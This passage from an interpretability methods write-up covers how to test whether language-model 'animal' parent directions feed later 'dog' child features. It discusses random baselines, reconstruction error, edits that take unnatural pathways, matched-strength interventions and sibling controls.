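Of the 10,632 country latents with enough data, only 25 changed the logits in one consistent direction. For another 19%, the changes varied within a few dimensions, and about 80% showed no clear structure. In the copying and similar tasks, 3 of 239 latents changed the logits in a consistent direction. This is partly expected, because a latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another should affect different logits in each.

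The effect of ablating an "animal" latent could depend on the prompt. Removing it might lower the logit of "animal" after "A dog is a kind of", but lower the logits of "dog" and "cat" after "The vet examined the". An experimenter who tests only one prompt could find a link that is absent in other prompts or miss one that is usually present. An average can also mislead. If the ablation lowers the activation of a later dog feature by 2 in half of the prompts and raises it by 2 in the rest, the average effect is 0 even though the individual effects are large. The test therefore needs many differently worded prompts, and the report should give the spread of the effects and the share with the expected sign.

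The parent effect can be stable even when the overall effect varies. Suppose each ablation changes the logits by a shared vector plus an equally long vector specific to the prompt, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two effects is then only 0.5, even though both include the shared vector. Measuring a quantity chosen in advance, such as the average logit of animal words minus that of other words, would detect the shared part.

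### Weak baselines

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. ("Hierarchical" refers to the slow and fast modules that update these states, not to parent and child features.) They trained dictionaries on the states and ablated either the 50 latents with the largest activations or 50 random latents. The table gives the change in each task's score in percentage points.

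| Experiment | Top 50 latents | 50 random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colors | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| Sudoku, retrained with the usual method | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| Sudoku, retrained with gradients through all updates | −29.64 | −29.63 |

None of the differences between top and random latents is statistically significant. Without the random column, the drop of 29.64 points in the last row would look like strong evidence that the top latents matter. Ablating a group of "animal" latents could reduce a later "dog" feature and mislead in the same way.

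Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is distributed rather than concentrated in a few latents. Their ranking by activation size can't establish this, because latents with large activations need not have large effects. They suggest ranking latents by estimated effect in future work.

The baseline may be a bigger problem. Their described procedure is to encode the state, set the chosen latents to zero, decode the result and compare the score with that of an unedited run. Both columns then include any damage from the dictionary's imperfect reconstruction. If that damage accounts for most of the 29.6 points, the columns would agree whichever latents were set to zero. Hoang and colleagues avoid this in their logit measurements by comparing two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without. Adding the reconstruction error back to the edited activation has the same purpose.

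Steering experiments also need a random baseline. Danilov and colleagues used a language model to judge whether steering had a consistent effect. To pass, the effect had to appear in at least 10 of 12 outputs for at least two of six combinations of prompt type and steering direction. When they steered with 50 random directions per layer, 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. None of these random directions made a persona behave like the default assistant, but some of the selected latents did. A visible effect is therefore weak evidence for a parent feature, and a specific effect predicted in advance is much stronger evidence.

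### Edits that work through an unused pathway

An edit can also produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues, whose three-unit network illustrated this earlier, found a likely case in GPT-2 Small. A sentence introduces Mary and John, then repeats John's name as the giver of something, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names and patched it between sentences with opposite orders. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name each patch removed. At 100%, the two names are equally likely on average.

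| Patched component | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, patching one direction has a large effect, although patching the whole activation has almost none. Removing the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero eliminates most of this effect. In the residual stream, most of the effect remains after the same kind of removal, and Makelov and colleagues consider patching there less prone to the problem. This is reassuring for tests of parent directions, because most of them edit the residual stream.

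Wu and colleagues dismiss the MLP result because the direction rarely changed the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often share a task, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Both measures are useful for testing a parent direction, because it can shift many logits without changing the top prediction.

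Wu and colleagues also argue that there is no single correct description of how the toy network copies its input. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. But they argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

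Grant and colleagues left open how to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made this question testable by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways are inactive on all the benchmark prompts but can respond to edits. Liu and Chen ran each edit with the pathways on and off to see which successful edits depended on them.

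Two common measures of distance from natural activations failed to identify these edits. On a task about gendered pronouns, they scored 0.21 to 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so the edits that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen's test restricts each later neuron to the range of values it takes on natural inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed neurons outside their natural range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

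To apply this test to an ablated parent, we must restrict each unit to its range over all natural inputs, not only those with the same output as the edited network. In the earlier network $B'$, separate child detectors produce the "animal" output (1), and removing $\mathbf{p}$ activates an extra unit that cancels it, so the output becomes "no animal" (0). The dog detector is always 0 on natural inputs with that output, so Liu and Chen's restriction would switch off both the dog detector and the extra unit, and the output would stay at 0. Using the range over all natural inputs would switch off only the extra unit, and the output would return to 1.

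It is unclear how often successful edits depend on pushing neurons outside their natural range when no pathways have been planted. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits did. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task when the directions were learned by distributed alignment search (DAS), but that search deliberately excluded the directions known to carry the answer. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their range were available during training, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. A parent direction trained to maximize its effect is therefore riskier than one estimated from activations alone.

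The training objective can also inflate an intervention's effect. For a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that intervening on a DAS direction at the last layer changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole input. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

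### Choosing and separating the directions

An experimenter can combine these precautions to test one link, here between "animal" and "dog". The experimenter averages the residual stream over sentences about cats, horses and other animals, and subtracts the average over similar sentences without animals. This difference, scaled to length 1, is the parent direction $\mathbf{p}$. The animal sentences exclude dogs so that the child being tested does not contribute to $\mathbf{p}$. To test a link from a dictionary, the experimenter uses the parent latent's decoder direction instead, after checking the direction's sign and how often the latent fires on animals.

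To find the dog refinement, the experimenter subtracts the average over sentences without animals from the average over dog sentences. The experimenter then removes the component along $\mathbf{p}$, as in the orthogonalized injections that Zhang proposed, and scales the remainder to length 1 to get $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$. The same steps give a refinement for a sibling, such as $\mathbf{r}_{\text{cat}}$. The test should not reuse the sentences from these estimates.

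### Intervening at matched strength

The natural size of the parent component is the average difference along $\mathbf{p}$ between sentences with and without animals. To remove the parent from a dog sentence, the experimenter sets the component along $\mathbf{p}$ to its average in sentences without animals, at every token from "dog" onward. To add the parent to a sentence without animals, the experimenter raises the component by its natural size. The experimenter removes and adds $\mathbf{p}$ alone, $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$ alone, and both together.

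If the parent component is naturally 10 units long and the dog refinement is 4, removing each completely makes the parent edit larger, so the comparison is unfair. The experimenter should therefore also change both by 4 units. Every control edit should have the same length and token positions as the edit it is compared with. Repeating the edits at a quarter and half of their natural size shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears suddenly, as it does in $B'$.

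### Measuring later child features and the output

The experimenter needs a measure of "dog" in a later layer that doesn't simply detect animals. If a "dog" latent in that layer has absorbed the parent direction, removing $\mathbf{p}$ will weaken it regardless of what the layers in between do. A linear probe trained to tell dogs from other animals is less likely to have this problem.

Some of the change in the probe's output will still come from the edit itself, because the residual stream carries it forward. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the probe's direction, $a$ its output before any threshold, and $\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}$ the edit at that token. If the experimenter edits only one layer, the contribution of the layers in between is

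$$\Delta_{\text{computed}} = \Delta a - \mathbf{e}\cdot(\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}).$$

Suppose the edit removes 10 units along $\mathbf{p}$, and $\mathbf{e}$ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with $\mathbf{p}$. The edit alone lowers the probe's output by 2. If the output falls by 5, the layers in between account for the other 3.

Danilov and colleagues made a similar correction when they measured how far steering moved later activations from the assistant toward a persona. They steered with 40 random latents and fitted a regression that predicts the shift based on a latent's cosine with the measured direction. They then subtracted the predicted shift for the latent of interest from its measured shift. Unlike the formula, this also removes the layers' typical response to an arbitrary edit.

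The experimenter also records the logits of animal words relative to other words, the logit difference between "dog" and "cat", and several unrelated features such as "truck". The baseline is the same run without the edit. If the edit passes through a dictionary, the baseline must include the same reconstruction error.

### Comparing with siblings and random pairs

Random directions of equal length show how much any edit disturbs the network. They are a weak control alone, because a real feature usually matters more than a random direction. A stronger test also pairs "dog" with unrelated parents, such as "vehicle" or "food", whose components are about as strong as the true parent's in the tested sentences. Pairs of words that occur in similar texts but have different parents make the comparison stricter, as with the random siblings in Zhang's study.

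The next table lists the results that would support each of the four claims about parents and children.

| Result | Comparison | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Removing $\mathbf{p}$ lowers the logits of animal words, and adding it elsewhere raises them | Random directions and unrelated parents have much smaller effects; horses and cats respond like dogs | Later layers read a shared parent direction |
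| Removing or adding $\mathbf{p}$ leaves the difference between "dog" and "cat" unchanged | Replacing $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$ with $\mathbf{r}_{\text{cat}}$ does change it | Parent changes leave child contrasts alone |
| Removing $\mathbf{p}$ lowers the computed part of the later dog feature | Removing an unrelated parent doesn't | Child features downstream depend on the parent |
| Removing $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$ leaves the logits of animal words unchanged | Removing the same length of $\mathbf{p}$ lowers them | Child changes leave the parent-level output alone |

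In the second row, the swap shows that the measurement can detect a change in the child contrast. Without the swap, "no change" could just mean that the prompt leaves little room for either word. For the third row, a further test is to add both directions to a sentence without animals. If the later dog feature rises by more than the sum of the effects of adding each direction alone, the parent probably gates it.

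If removing $\mathbf{p}$ weakens "truck" as much as "dog", the edit has probably disrupted the network in general. If it weakens "dog" and "cat" but not "horse", the direction may represent pets instead of animals. After a null result, the experimenter should replace the whole activation of a dog sentence with that of a matching sentence without animals, at the same tokens. If this also leaves the later dog feature unchanged, the model is getting the information from somewhere else, and the test can't show whether the feature depends on the parent.

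If the results support a claim, the experimenter repeats the edits while keeping later units within their natural ranges, to check whether the effect depends on a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Tests on one family of features can establish only the link within that family. A claim about how the network treats hierarchies in general requires testing many families and counting each one once, because a thousand sentences about dogs still test only one parent-child pair.
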